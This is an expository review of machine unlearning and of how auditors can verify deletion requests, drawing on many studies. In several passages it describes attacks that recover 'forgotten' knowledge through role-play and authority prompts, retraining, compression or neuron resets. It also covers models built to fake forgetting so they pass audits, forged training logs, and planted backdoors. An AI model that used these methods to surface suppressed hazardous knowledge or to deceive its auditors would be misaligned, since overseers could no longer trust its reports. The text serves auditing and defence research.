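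Anything weaker is approximate unlearning. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) divides it into certified methods, which come with a proof that the two distributions are close, and heuristic methods, which have no guarantee. Most methods for large neural networks are heuristic.

The best-known way to reduce the computation needed for exact unlearning is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated). The developer splits the data into, say, 20 shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers, for example by a vote. Alice's chat affects only one model, so the developer can remove its influence by retraining that model without the chat. The developer also trains each model on its shard one slice at a time and saves a checkpoint after each slice, so retraining can start just before the slice that contains her chat.

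SISA saves less as requests accumulate. If $k$ requests fall at random on $S$ shards, the developer has to retrain an average share of

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^k$$

of the models. With 20 shards, that is 5% for one request, 64% for 20 requests and 99% for 100. In tests on an image classifier, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found SISA only 4–14 times as fast as full retraining. Each model also learns from just a fraction of the data, which would probably be a serious handicap for a language model.

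Bhattacharjee and colleagues designed a classifier for which forgetting is subtraction. A fixed formula, chosen before anyone sees the data, turns each image $z$ into a list of numbers $\phi_z$. If $y_z$ is the image's label, the weights are

$$W=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}B, \qquad G=\sum_z \phi_z\phi_z^{\top}, \qquad B=\sum_z \phi_z y_z^{\top}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a setting that keeps the weights small. The data affect $W$ only through the two sums, so the developer can remove an image's influence by subtracting its terms and solving for $W$ again. The researchers extended this method to later steps in which the system chooses $\lambda$ and labels new images. For all 2,400 deletion requests, the result matched full retraining, apart from rounding errors.

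The guarantee comes with lower accuracy. This classifier got 49% right on a standard set of images in ten categories, while an ordinary neural network in the same paper got 92.7%. Using features from a large pretrained network raised accuracy to 98%, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the images used to train that network. The experiments did not include language models.

### What a certificate guarantees

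Certified removal allows a small difference from the retrained reference. For every set $T$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[U(A(D),F)\in T]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D\setminus F)\in T]+\delta$$

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. The smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are, the closer the method comes to exact unlearning, and at zero it is exact.

The inequality limits what any membership inference test can achieve. Such a test tries to tell whether a given example was in a model's training data. Let $T$ contain all the models for which the test answers "yes, this model learned from Alice's chat". The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate, meaning how often the test says yes about a model that learned from the chat and then unlearned it. The probability on the right is the false-positive rate, meaning how often it says yes about a model that never saw the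 chat. Therefore

$$\text{true-positive rate}\le e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{false-positive rate}+\delta$$

With $\varepsilon=1$, a negligible $\delta$ and a false-positive rate of 1%, the test can detect at most 2.7% of the models that had learned from the chat. With $\varepsilon=5$, the limit is 148%, which doesn't constrain the test because no detection rate can exceed 100%. A company that advertises certified removal should therefore say what $\varepsilon$ is.

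The usual method makes one calculated correction to the weights and adds random noise to hide the remaining error. The original proof covers simple, linear models. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the noise lowered accuracy from 96.2% to 94.8%.

Neither certified nor exact unlearning protects people whose data was deleted from an attacker who kept the old model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with exact deletion. An attacker who had only the new model did no better than guessing at whose data had been deleted. When the attacker had both models, the attack ranked a randomly chosen deleted example as more likely to have been deleted than a randomly chosen undeleted one 95% of the time after a batch of 250 deletions, and 99.98% of the time after a single deletion.

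The 2026 survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* notes that retraining a modern large language model for comparison is computationally infeasible. Developers instead use heuristic methods, such as extra training that makes certain answers less likely, and researchers judge the results by indirect tests.

### Comparing outputs with a retrained model

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, uses small models and invented facts to make a comparison practical. It has 200 fictional authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers train a model on the full set, apply an unlearning method to 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, and compare the result with a model trained only on the others.

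TOFU's main score, forget quality, is based on the probabilities that two models assign to answers, not on the answers they write. For each question about a forgotten author, it measures how likely several wrong answers are under each model, relative to a correct one. *Co-LMLM* (2026) explains that the score is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two models. A score close to 1 means the test found almost no difference.

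With few questions, a high p-value is weak evidence that the models are the same. When 1% of the authors are to be forgotten, there are only 40 questions. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the cut-off where the two models differ most in how many scores fall below it. That difference must reach 13 questions to be significant at the usual 5% level. A forget quality of 0.919 corresponds to a difference of five questions, and 0.999 to a difference of three.

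In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues used TOFU to test six unlearning methods on Llama-3.2-3B, a model with three billion weights. The researchers work at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and Microsoft Research publicized the study in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (30 November 2026).

Two of the methods, SPUL and ICUL, add material to the prompt without changing the weights. The researchers excluded them from the later attacks because their forget quality fell almost to zero as the number of forgotten authors grew. SPUL scored 0.266 when forgetting 1% of the authors and 0.001 when forgetting 10%. But this drop is not evidence that SPUL forgot less well, because forget quality is a p-value, and a larger sample lowers it even if the models stay equally different. The score of 0.266 corresponds to a largest difference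 of 22.5 percentage points on 40 questions, and 0.001 to about 14 points on 400.

### Asking in other ways

The other four methods change the weights. To test them, Gupta and colleagues had a second language model write prompts meant to extract the answers to the 40 questions about two forgotten authors. It used eight styles of prompt, including role play, claims of authority and encyclopedia entries to complete, and revised prompts that failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed. Any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

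| Unlearning method | Forget quality | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| None | Not applicable | 87.5% |

On these figures, unlearning made very little difference. Some replies are strong evidence that information survived. After NPO, for example, the model repeated word for word a long sentence about how one author's style came from his father's artistic skills and his mother's sociological expertise. The paper highlights a weaker example. After SimNPO, the model correctly said that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, but anyone could guess that from the name.

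The percentages probably include many replies that reveal nothing. In one example, the model answered that an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when the correct answer was a florist and a game developer, and the scoring model gave this 0.739. A person who checked ten replies disagreed with the automatic verdict on three. Two of the seven supposed leaks in this sample were wrong answers. The researchers chose the ten to cover different methods and attacks, so the sample doesn't give an error rate for the whole study.

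The study also reports no attack success rate for a model that had never seen the two authors. Suppose such a model scored 50%, through lucky guesses and generous marking. NPO's 72.8% would then mean that about 60% of the recoverable information remained, since

$$\frac{72.8-50}{87.5-50}\approx 0.61$$

If the model scored 70%, only 16% would remain. The clean agents in AfterDeleteBench served this purpose, and a TOFU model trained only on the other authors could serve it here.

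Prompts in the "direct" style did little more than ask the question and mention the model's training data, yet they succeeded 77.5–82.5% of the time. Multiple-choice prompts did worst, at 45–70%. Clever prompting may therefore not explain the contrast with forget quality. Forget quality measures the relative probabilities of prepared answers, so a model can score well on it and still write the correct answer when asked.

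Gupta and colleagues asked the 40 questions in seven other languages and counted a leak in only 2.95% of 1,116 replies. They detected leaks by measuring word overlap with a reference answer, which could miss a correct reply in another language or script. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses a version of TOFU with matching facts in five languages, so researchers can remove a fact in one language and test for it in another.

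An auditor should also ask each question more than once, because a model's answers usually vary. If a model gives Alice's code 1% of the time, asking once will probably miss it, but asking 64 times has a 47% chance of producing it at least once. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) includes a test that collects 64 answers per question.

### Was this text in the training data?

Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on than to similar text outside the training data, and membership inference uses this difference to infer whether a text was in the training data. After unlearning, the model should assign the forgotten text about the same probability as the retrained reference model does.

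Gupta and colleagues included such a test, in which the ideal score is zero. On the task of forgetting 1% of the authors, SimNPO scored 4.28, NPO 29.43 and RMU −29.93. Despite its score of 29.43, NPO had a forget quality of 0.919, so a model can closely match the reference on one measure and differ widely from it on another.

Unlearning can also go too far and make Alice's message stand out by making it much less likely than it would be in a model that was never trained on it. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes an attack that uses such unusual behaviour to reconstruct the questions a model was supposed to forget, without needing to recover the answers. For example, if a model answered questions about every building except Alice's, that would reveal that someone had asked for that building to be forgotten.

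Membership inference may be the wrong test if Alice cares about the code itself. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that membership inference estimates whether a particular text was in the training data, not whether the model knows a particular fact. The model could have learned the same code from her building manager's message.

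### Retraining on some of the forgotten facts

Deeb and Roger proposed a stricter definition of removal. If the correct answer to a question had been different, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. For the door code, someone with the weights should have no better reason to guess 74200 than 74201. If $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning method, this means that

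$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a language model, so researchers tested it with an attack. They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion weights, to remove sets of facts such as the years of 20th-century events. They divided each set into five parts, retrained the model on four of them (628 questions) and tested it on the fifth (157 questions). If unlearning had only suppressed this type of fact, retraining on some facts might make the model answer questions about the others. If unlearning had removed the facts, retraining on four parts should not improve the model's answers on the fifth.

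For facts the model had learned in its original training, accuracy on the fifth part returned to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing can raise this figure above the share of facts that survived. If the original model scored 80%, a model that had lost everything would still get about 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 31%. The observed 88% is far above that, so most of the information must have remained.

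The result was different for randomly generated birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model shortly before trying to remove them. Two of the methods kept recovery below 35%, but recovery remained high for RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that recently added knowledge is more superficial and so easier to remove. In TOFU, the model also learns the facts shortly before unlearning, so the benchmark may make unlearning look more effective than it is for older knowledge.

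A low recovery rate doesn't prove that a model has lost the facts. Deeb and Roger warn that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. In one experiment, they made a model hide some birthdays while still giving others. Retraining raised accuracy on the hidden ones from 35% to 83%, but it might not undo other forms of concealment.

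### Did the test teach the model?

Retraining a model to find out what it remembers could teach it the answers. Earlier studies, such as *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), tried to prevent this by leaving the answers out of the retraining data. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that leaving them out is not always enough.

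Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it could not have seen TOFU's fictional authors. After training on 100, 200 or 500 questions about some of these authors, it did significantly better on questions about the others, evidently because it had picked up patterns that the questions share. If an unlearned model improves in the same way, an auditor could mistake this new learning for recovered memory.

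Prompts can contain answers too. One attack searches for a string of 100 tokens that makes an unlearned model answer correctly when placed before any question. It reached nearly 55% accuracy on about 1,300 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Feng and colleagues calculated that storing that many correct answers takes about $1{,}300\times\log_2 4\times 0.55\approx 1{,}430$ bits. A 100-token string from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about $100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx 1{,}500$ bits, so the prompt could contain all of those answers.

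The prompt had room for the answers but may not have contained them. The researchers built it from fewer than ten questions, so the answers to the rest would have had to come from a model. They could have come from the original model, which could still answer those questions and which the attack used to guide its search. Feng and colleagues showed that such a leak is possible. They trained a small model until it had memorized the test, then used it to find a prompt that raised the accuracy of an untouched copy of the model from 39.9% to 53.8%.

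The splitting method handles this objection well for the birthdays because the dates are random, so learning some of them gives no information about the rest. As a necessary control, Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. Its best score on the held-out part was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the retraining taught it very little.

The answer is less complete for facts from the original training, where Deeb and Roger found the 88% recovery, because no version of Llama 3 without those facts was available as a control. They removed overlapping questions and chose subjects with little in common, but small patterns could remain, such as a tendency for correct years to fall between the wrong ones. They also compared the unlearned model with an original that had received the same retraining. This accounts for the general effect of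 retraining, but it can't separate recovered facts from patterns that both models learned. Such patterns would have to be very strong to explain most of the result.

Feng and colleagues also object that results depend on the type of question. Their 100-token attack almost restored a model's accuracy when it had to choose a letter, but hardly helped when they compared the probabilities the model gave to the full answers. Deeb and Roger removed facts using ordinary sentences and tested for them with multiple-choice questions, so their result doesn't depend on using the same format for both. It still doesn't show how often the model would reveal a fact in conversation.

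### Compressing the model

Developers often compress a model before release by storing each weight less precisely. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that this compression can restore a substantial part of what unlearning had suppressed.

Suppose unlearning changed a weight from 0.42 to 0.43. A four-bit format allows only 16 different values. If those values are 0.1 apart, both weights round to 0.4 and the change disappears. An eight-bit format allows 256 values over the same range, about 0.006 apart, so the change would survive. An unlearning method that makes many small changes is therefore more likely to fail at four bits than at eight.

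Compressing a model by simply rounding its weights uses no text, so it can't teach the model Alice's code. If the code reappears after compression, the information was already in the weights, which makes this test less vulnerable to Feng and colleagues' objection than retraining is. If the code doesn't reappear, the unlearning may just have made changes too large for rounding to undo, or compression may have damaged the model's ability to answer. An auditor should still test the compressed version if that is the one the company offers to users.

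### Looking inside the network

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no score based only on a model's outputs can show that information has left its inner layers. For any model that passes such a test, someone could build a second one that also contains all the internal features the model had before unlearning, connected to the output by weights of zero. The two would answer every question identically, but only the second would still contain the forgotten information.

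The difference might not matter to an outside user, because no question could extract the information while the weights stayed at zero. It would matter if the company trained the model further or someone stole the weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed this in an image classifier that had learned a backdoor, which made it give an attacker's chosen answer whenever an image contained a certain pattern. Editing a single layer, either the last or a middle one, cut the backdoor's success rate from 77–100% to 1.5–7.8%. After the last layer was edited, one training step on 120 clean images and eight with the pattern brought the rate back to 76–100%. After the middle layer was edited, the backdoor took five steps to return. A model that had never had the backdoor stayed at 1–2% after one step, so that step could not have taught the pattern.

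An auditor with the weights can look for leftover information using a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activity of one layer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried 14 ways to make a small network forget the digit 3. Nearly all of them reduced its accuracy on that digit to 0.6% or less, but none of the heuristic methods gave the same results on every probe as networks retrained without 3s. Retrained networks are needed for comparison because even a network that has never seen a 3 can partly tell it apart by its resemblance to other digits. Deeb and Roger note that probes can fail on models treated with the unlearning method RMU, even though clever prompts still recover the knowledge.

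Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined language models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They conclude that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the main figures. When asked to pick one of four lettered answers, some models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the written answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first for most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

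They also found signs of how the models suppressed the answers. In some, text about cybersecurity seemed to disrupt the model's calculations. In others, the correct answer appeared partway through the network but was suppressed near the output. For two methods, removing a single direction of change from the model's internal activity raised the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state restored some of the suppressed answers.

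The ranking is the strongest of these results because it uses nothing from the original model. Resetting neurons does use the original model, so it could in principle put back information that unlearning had removed. The problem is larger in *Representational Inertia* (2026), which restores knowledge by inserting the original model's internal activity into the unlearned one, and the paper acknowledges that the original may supply the answers. However, an adjustment calculated from the unlearned model alone recovered part of the lost performance, so at least some of the knowledge had survived.

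The language models in these experiments had at most about eight billion weights. Commercial assistants generally run on much larger models, and it is unclear how well the results apply to them. Outsiders can't repeat most of these tests on a commercial model, because retraining, probes and changes to neurons all require access to the weights.

### Producing text that was removed from training

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Weren’t Explicitly Trained On*, by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, shows that a model can produce deleted text even after exact unlearning. A correct answer, which this section has so far treated as evidence that unlearning failed, is therefore not proof of failure.

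Researchers trained language models with between 304 million and 2.8 billion weights and looked for passages that the models could complete word for word. They found 76,648 such passages for the smallest model and 175,813 for the largest. They then deleted those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete many of the deleted passages.

The researchers' weaker filter removed only exact copies, so a passage with one changed word could stay. Their stronger filter removed every training text that shared even a short run of tokens with a deleted passage. The model then completed fewer of the deleted passages, but it still completed some. Most of those were common phrases, templates or simple patterns that a model can continue without having seen them.

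Liu and colleagues also made models produce a text without training them on any run of words from it. They took a recent news sentence about the sprinter Noah Lyles, cut it into fragments, changed the capitalization and filled the gaps with random tokens. After about ten training steps on this seemingly meaningless text, a model could complete the original sentence. The method worked on models with 500 million to seven billion weights.

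If a model reproduces a stock phrase from Alice's chat, that is almost no evidence that the chat was in its training data. Her door code is much better evidence, since a random guess has a one in 100,000 chance of being right. But even the code could have come from another message, or from fragments that a search for 74200 would miss. The model could therefore still give her code even if the company had retrained it without her chat.

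*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* argues that unlearning therefore can't be a general solution for controlling what a generative model does. In its Spiderman example, a developer can remove particular images of him from the training data or try to stop the model from drawing anything that resembles him, but success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. Alice similarly has to decide whether she wants her chat removed from training or the code kept out of answers. Questioning the model can reveal whether it still gives the code, but evidence that the company removed her chat would have to come mainly from the company's training records.

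## When the company being checked supplies the evidence

An operator usually runs the model that an auditor questions, keeps the training records and signs the certificates. This evidence can help an honest operator find its own mistakes, but a dishonest one can fake evidence of a deletion to avoid paying for retraining and to keep a model that works well.

### What a signed receipt proves

Suppose the company sends Alice a deletion receipt: "We deleted message 5531 and everything derived from it on 3 March at 14:02." The company signs the receipt with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character of the receipt has been changed.

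The signature proves that someone with the company's key made this statement. If the door code turns up in April, Alice can show exactly what the company told her, and the company can't easily deny it. But the signature doesn't prove that the statement is true, because a company that had copied the message beforehand could sign the same receipt. The time on the receipt is also the company's own claim, and an independent timestamping service could confirm only that the receipt existed by a certain moment.

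A receipt can also leak the deleted information. To identify the message without quoting it, the company might include its hash, a fixed-length fingerprint calculated from the text. Anyone who guessed the wording of Alice's message could calculate the hash for each of the 100,000 possible codes and see which one matched. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the message before calculating the hash, as long as outsiders never learn the number.

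If the company trained a model on Alice's chat, it might state in the receipt that it has removed the chat's influence. To check this, an auditor could ask for the new model's weights and a log of how the company trained it.

### The same weights from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that neither the weights nor the log is enough. A model learns in small steps. At each step, the training software takes a batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change. If $w_t$ are the current weights, $x_1,\dots,x_b$ the examples in the batch and $\eta$ the size of the step, then

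$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla L(w_t,x_i)$$

Here $L$ measures the model's error, and the gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the error grows fastest. Only a batch's average gradient affects the weights. If a batch without Alice's chat has the same average gradient as the batch that contained it, either batch could have produced the same weights.

A training log records the batch used at each step and the weights before and after it. An auditor can repeat a step and check that the result is within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the recorded weights. To avoid retraining, a dishonest company can keep the old model and replace only the logged batches that contained Alice's chat. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. The company then appears to have trained the model without her chat, although the model hasn't changed.

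They prove that forging is possible when batches are large enough, because the averages of large random batches are very similar. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the update from a single example, the probability that a batch's update differs from the overall mean by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

As $b$ grows, this approaches zero, so almost any batch can replace any other. But the proof gives little guidance for realistic batches. If $\sigma$ is 0.01 and the tolerance is one millionth, the formula isn't useful until a batch contains more than 100 million examples.

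Thudi and colleagues also tried forging on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They generated random batches without the example they wanted to hide and kept the batch that best reproduced the recorded step. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was about $10^{-6}$. It stayed below $10^{-4}$ even when they chose from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images.

Testing each batch took as much computation as one training step. At this batch size, one pass through the data takes 60 steps, so forging takes less computation than retraining only if the company tries fewer than 60 batches for each step it replaces. If a model is trained for 100,000 steps and Alice's chat appears in only one, the company could try thousands of batches for that step and still avoid nearly all the computation of retraining.

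Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only claim an auditor can check is that the company followed a particular procedure. This conclusion depends partly on how unlearning is defined. Exact unlearning requires the new model to be a typical result of retraining without the chat, not just a possible one, and a company that picked its batches at random would almost never pick the forged ones. But nobody can tell from the weights whether the company did pick at random, so the auditor still has to check the procedure.

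### How hard it is to forge a log

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, reply that a careful auditor would catch existing forgeries, because the tolerance only has to allow for rounding. Computers round after each addition, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$, and a graphics processor may add numbers in a different order each time.

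The researchers measured these differences by repeating training steps on four small models with 1,601 to 5.7 million weights. For a digit-reading network like the one in the forging experiment, honest repetitions on the same type of processor differed by about $10^{-8}$. A forged step with an error of $10^{-6}$ would be off by about 100 times that amount.

When the forger had to replace every example in a batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest ones in two of the three number formats tested. Replacing a single example was easier, but at standard precision the errors were still about ten to nearly 100,000 times the honest ones. A forger also has to succeed at every step that used the example, including early steps, when the model has not yet learned the example and its effect is large.

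The reply is weakest for the kind of model that might have learned Alice's code. When training used bfloat16, a less precise number format, and the forger had to replace one example in a batch of 100, some forged errors were no larger than honest ones. Developers often train large language models in this format, with very large batches, and may use a text only once. Her chat would then slightly affect only one training step, which is the easiest case for a forger. Suliman and colleagues did not test models of that size.

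Choosing a tolerance is also difficult. When the researchers switched off the random ordering of additions, repeating a step on the same type of processor gave exactly the same weights. On a different type, the weights from an honest repeat differed by as much as $10^{-6}$, the same as the error Thudi and colleagues reported for a forgery. An auditor who allowed only $10^{-8}$ could reject an honest company because of its hardware, while one who allowed $10^{-6}$ might accept a forgery. Baluta and colleagues, whose work Suliman and colleagues discuss, would allow no difference, which requires the original hardware, software and random seeds.

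The auditor also has to find the forged step. Alice's chat doesn't appear in the forged log, so nothing marks where it was. An auditor who repeats only a small random sample of the steps will probably miss the forged one. A complete log also takes a lot of storage. A model with eight billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving it after each of 100,000 steps would take 1.6 million gigabytes.

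Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, asked how rare suitable replacements are. They treat each possible example as a point in a space with $d$ dimensions, one for each number that describes it. Under certain mathematical conditions, the volume of the region whose gradients are within $\varepsilon$ of the original shrinks at least as fast as

$$\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

where $r$ is less than $d$ and depends on the model. For linear regression, $r$ is 2. With 22 dimensions, a tolerance ten times smaller therefore makes this limit on the volume ten billion times smaller. A company that picks examples at random will almost never find a suitable one.

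Dixit and colleagues suggest that forged examples would therefore look unusual, and that a statistical test could detect them. The small volume alone doesn't show this, because, as they acknowledge, a forger can calculate a suitable example instead of searching for one. The region also always contains near-copies of the original, and a near-copy of a photograph would look ordinary. An auditor who had the original could search for these. Text gives a forger less freedom, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount.

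These replies make it risky for a company to forge a log when the auditor has full records and suitable hardware, but they don't help an auditor who receives only the final weights.

### Outputs that imitate forgetting

Without a log, an auditor can still test the model. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, warns that companies may report only the tests their models pass. If a model that has forgotten nothing has a 20% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it has an 89% chance of passing at least one test out of ten. The auditor should therefore choose the tests in advance and see all the results.

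That precaution doesn't help if the company manipulates the answers. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) made image classifiers appear to have forgotten certain images without changing their internal representations, the patterns of activity that a network calculates before it produces an answer. They then applied three common checks, which looked at accuracy on those images, membership inference, and changes in the probabilities the model gave to its answers.

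The deception passed the checks in 97.0% of trials when the request covered a whole category of images or all the pictures of one person, and in 97.7% when the request covered individual images. The lowest pass rate for any combination of check and dataset was 94.2%.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues had already proved that a model's outputs cannot show what remains in its inner layers. The new result is that a company could deliberately exploit this to pass checks that researchers use, while the model still works well on other images. Running all three checks would probably add little protection, because they all rely on answers the company controls.

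### Comparing internal activity

Zhou and colleagues propose examining the representations instead. The auditor runs the same images through the model from before the deletion and the model from after it. Half are images the company claims to have removed, and half are similar images it kept. For each image, the auditor measures whether:

- different units in the network have become active;
- the overall pattern of activity points in a different direction;
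- the network now represents the image as similar to different images;
- the image has moved away from others with the same label.

Any further training changes a network somewhat, so the check compares the two groups. If $S_j(x)$ is the change in image $x$ on measure $j$, adjusted to a common scale, $F$ is the set of forgotten images and $R$ the set of retained ones, the gap is

$$G_j=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x\in F}S_j(x)-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}S_j(x)$$

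The auditor then shuffles the "forgotten" and "retained" labels many times to see how large a gap arises by chance. The auditor accepts the company's claim only if at least two of the four measures show a gap too large to attribute to chance.

The check accepted real unlearning in 98.9% of trials for whole categories and 94.9% for individual images. It rejected the deceptive models in 99.5% and 99.8% of trials, respectively. These are very good results, but "real unlearning" here means that the researchers had run one of six unlearning methods, four of them approximate. The check shows that the model now processes the forgotten images differently, not that the information is gone. In the tests on language models described earlier, approximate methods often only hid the information.

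The check also often accepts incomplete deletion. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues carried out only part of a request and then audited the model as if they had completed it.

| Share of the request carried out | Accepted, whole category | Accepted, individual images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| 75% | 84.2% | 64.7% |
| All | 99.6% | 96.1% |

A company that left a quarter of the images in its training data would therefore usually pass. The check was better at detecting a model that had received extra training on the images it was supposed to forget. It wrongly accepted such models 3.2% of the time for whole categories and 7.1% for individual images.

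This method would be hard to use for Alice's chat. The experiments covered only image classifiers, and in the main ones, requests to forget individual images removed 10% of the training data. With one forgotten example and one retained example, there are only two ways to assign the labels, so shuffling them could never rule out chance.

The auditor also needs the original model, so the company has to keep the version that learned from Alice's chat until the audit is over. Finally, the method depends on the software running the models to report their internal activity accurately. Even if it does, the company could submit one model to the auditor and use another to answer its customers.

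### Markers planted by data owners

Data owners can prepare their own test by adding a marker to their data before handing it over for training. The marker pairs an unusual pattern with an invented response. A model trained on the data may learn to give that response whenever the pattern appears, as in the backdoor experiments described earlier. After asking for deletion, the owners enter the pattern and check whether the model still gives the response.

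Suppose models that learned the marker give the planted response 90% of the time and other models give it 10% of the time. If the owner tries the pattern five times, a model that never learned the marker has a one in 100,000 chance of giving the planted response every time. Five planted responses would therefore be very strong evidence that the data still affects the model.

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes earlier work that used backdoors in this way. Even if the response disappears, the company may have removed only the marker, or just suppressed it, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did with their backdoor.

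A company also has good reason to filter out markers before training, because attackers plant backdoors in the same way. If it removes the markers but trains on the rest of the data, the model will pass the test even if the company never deletes anything.

Alice would have needed to plan this before the company trained its model, so a marker can't help with a message she regrets later. A single message would also rarely be enough to teach a large model a new response. The method suits someone who supplies many examples better, such as a hospital or a photo agency.

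### Hardware that reports what it ran

Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read its data or alter the program running in it. The chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program by its hash. Unlike a deletion receipt, an attestation has a signature that the company cannot produce itself, as long as the hardware works as intended.

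In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, Weng and colleagues used Intel's version, SGX, for unlearning. A program in the protected area trains a model on users' data. When a user asks for deletion, the program trains a new model without that data, using SISA to reduce the amount of retraining. The user has to trust that SGX works correctly, that nobody can forge its signatures, and that nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash.

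The attestation would look the same if the company had saved Alice's chat elsewhere or trained another model on it outside the protected area.

The company might also forge the training while following the rules. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a program can carry out every calculation correctly on batches that the company has chosen to imitate the effect of the deleted data. The procedure therefore has to control how the company chooses the batches as well as the calculations it runs on them.

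### Proving retraining without revealing the data

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Before deletion, the company publishes separate commitments to its dataset and model. A commitment is a short code that prevents the company from changing the contents later but doesn't reveal them. After retraining, the company publishes a commitment to the new model and proves that running the prescribed training on the committed data without Alice's chat produces that model.

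According to Wang and colleagues, an earlier system did this by moving the hashes of deleted examples from one public list to another, which revealed how many examples people had deleted and where they had been in the dataset. Their own system leaves the dataset as it is and gives each example a secret bit $b_i$, which is 1 if training should use the example and 0 if it should ignore it. If $g_i$ is the gradient for example $i$, the average becomes

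$$\frac{\sum_i b_i\,g_i}{\sum_i b_i}$$

Alice checks and signs the commitment to the bits for her own data. At every later request, the company must prove that it combined the new bits with the old ones so that a 0 can never turn back into a 1. It therefore can't return her chat to the training data.

Drawing the batches from a verifiable random function makes forging harder. The function produces unpredictable numbers, along with a proof that they were computed correctly. If a company deletes one of 1,024 examples and can choose its own batches of ten, it has about $3.3\times10^{23}$ to pick from. With the random function, it gets only 103 batches in each pass through the data. This works only if the company can't try many keys or inputs and keep whichever gives the best batches.

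Even with random batches, another example can have almost the same effect as the deleted one, such as a message from Alice's building manager that contains the same code. The system can prove which examples have gradients close to her chat's, but Wang and colleagues leave open what the company should do with them. Removing them would delete other people's data, and someone could abuse a rule requiring their removal to damage the model. It is also debatable whether using the manager's message counts as forging, since honest retraining would use it too.

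The researchers measured the computing resources needed for one training step with 50 examples on a computer with an Intel Core i5 processor and 16 gigabytes of memory.

| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Proving a step of linear regression | 0.37 seconds |
| Proving a step of a small neural network | 0.94 seconds |
| Proving which examples resemble the deleted one | 0.62 seconds |
| Checking a proof | 0.2 seconds |
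| One-time setup | 8.9 seconds |

Each proof is only 192 bytes. More training steps make a proof take longer to create, but they don't make it larger or slower to check, so checking would be easy even for Alice.

The neural network had four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs, with about 40 weights in total. If the proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a single step for a model with eight billion weights would take about six years on the same machine. Faster computers and better proof systems would reduce this time considerably, but the method is still very far from practical for a commercial language model.

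*ZK-APEX* (2025) may require less computation because it applies zero-knowledge proofs to approximate unlearning, which avoids full retraining. Such a proof can show that the company ran the method correctly, but not that the method removes the information.

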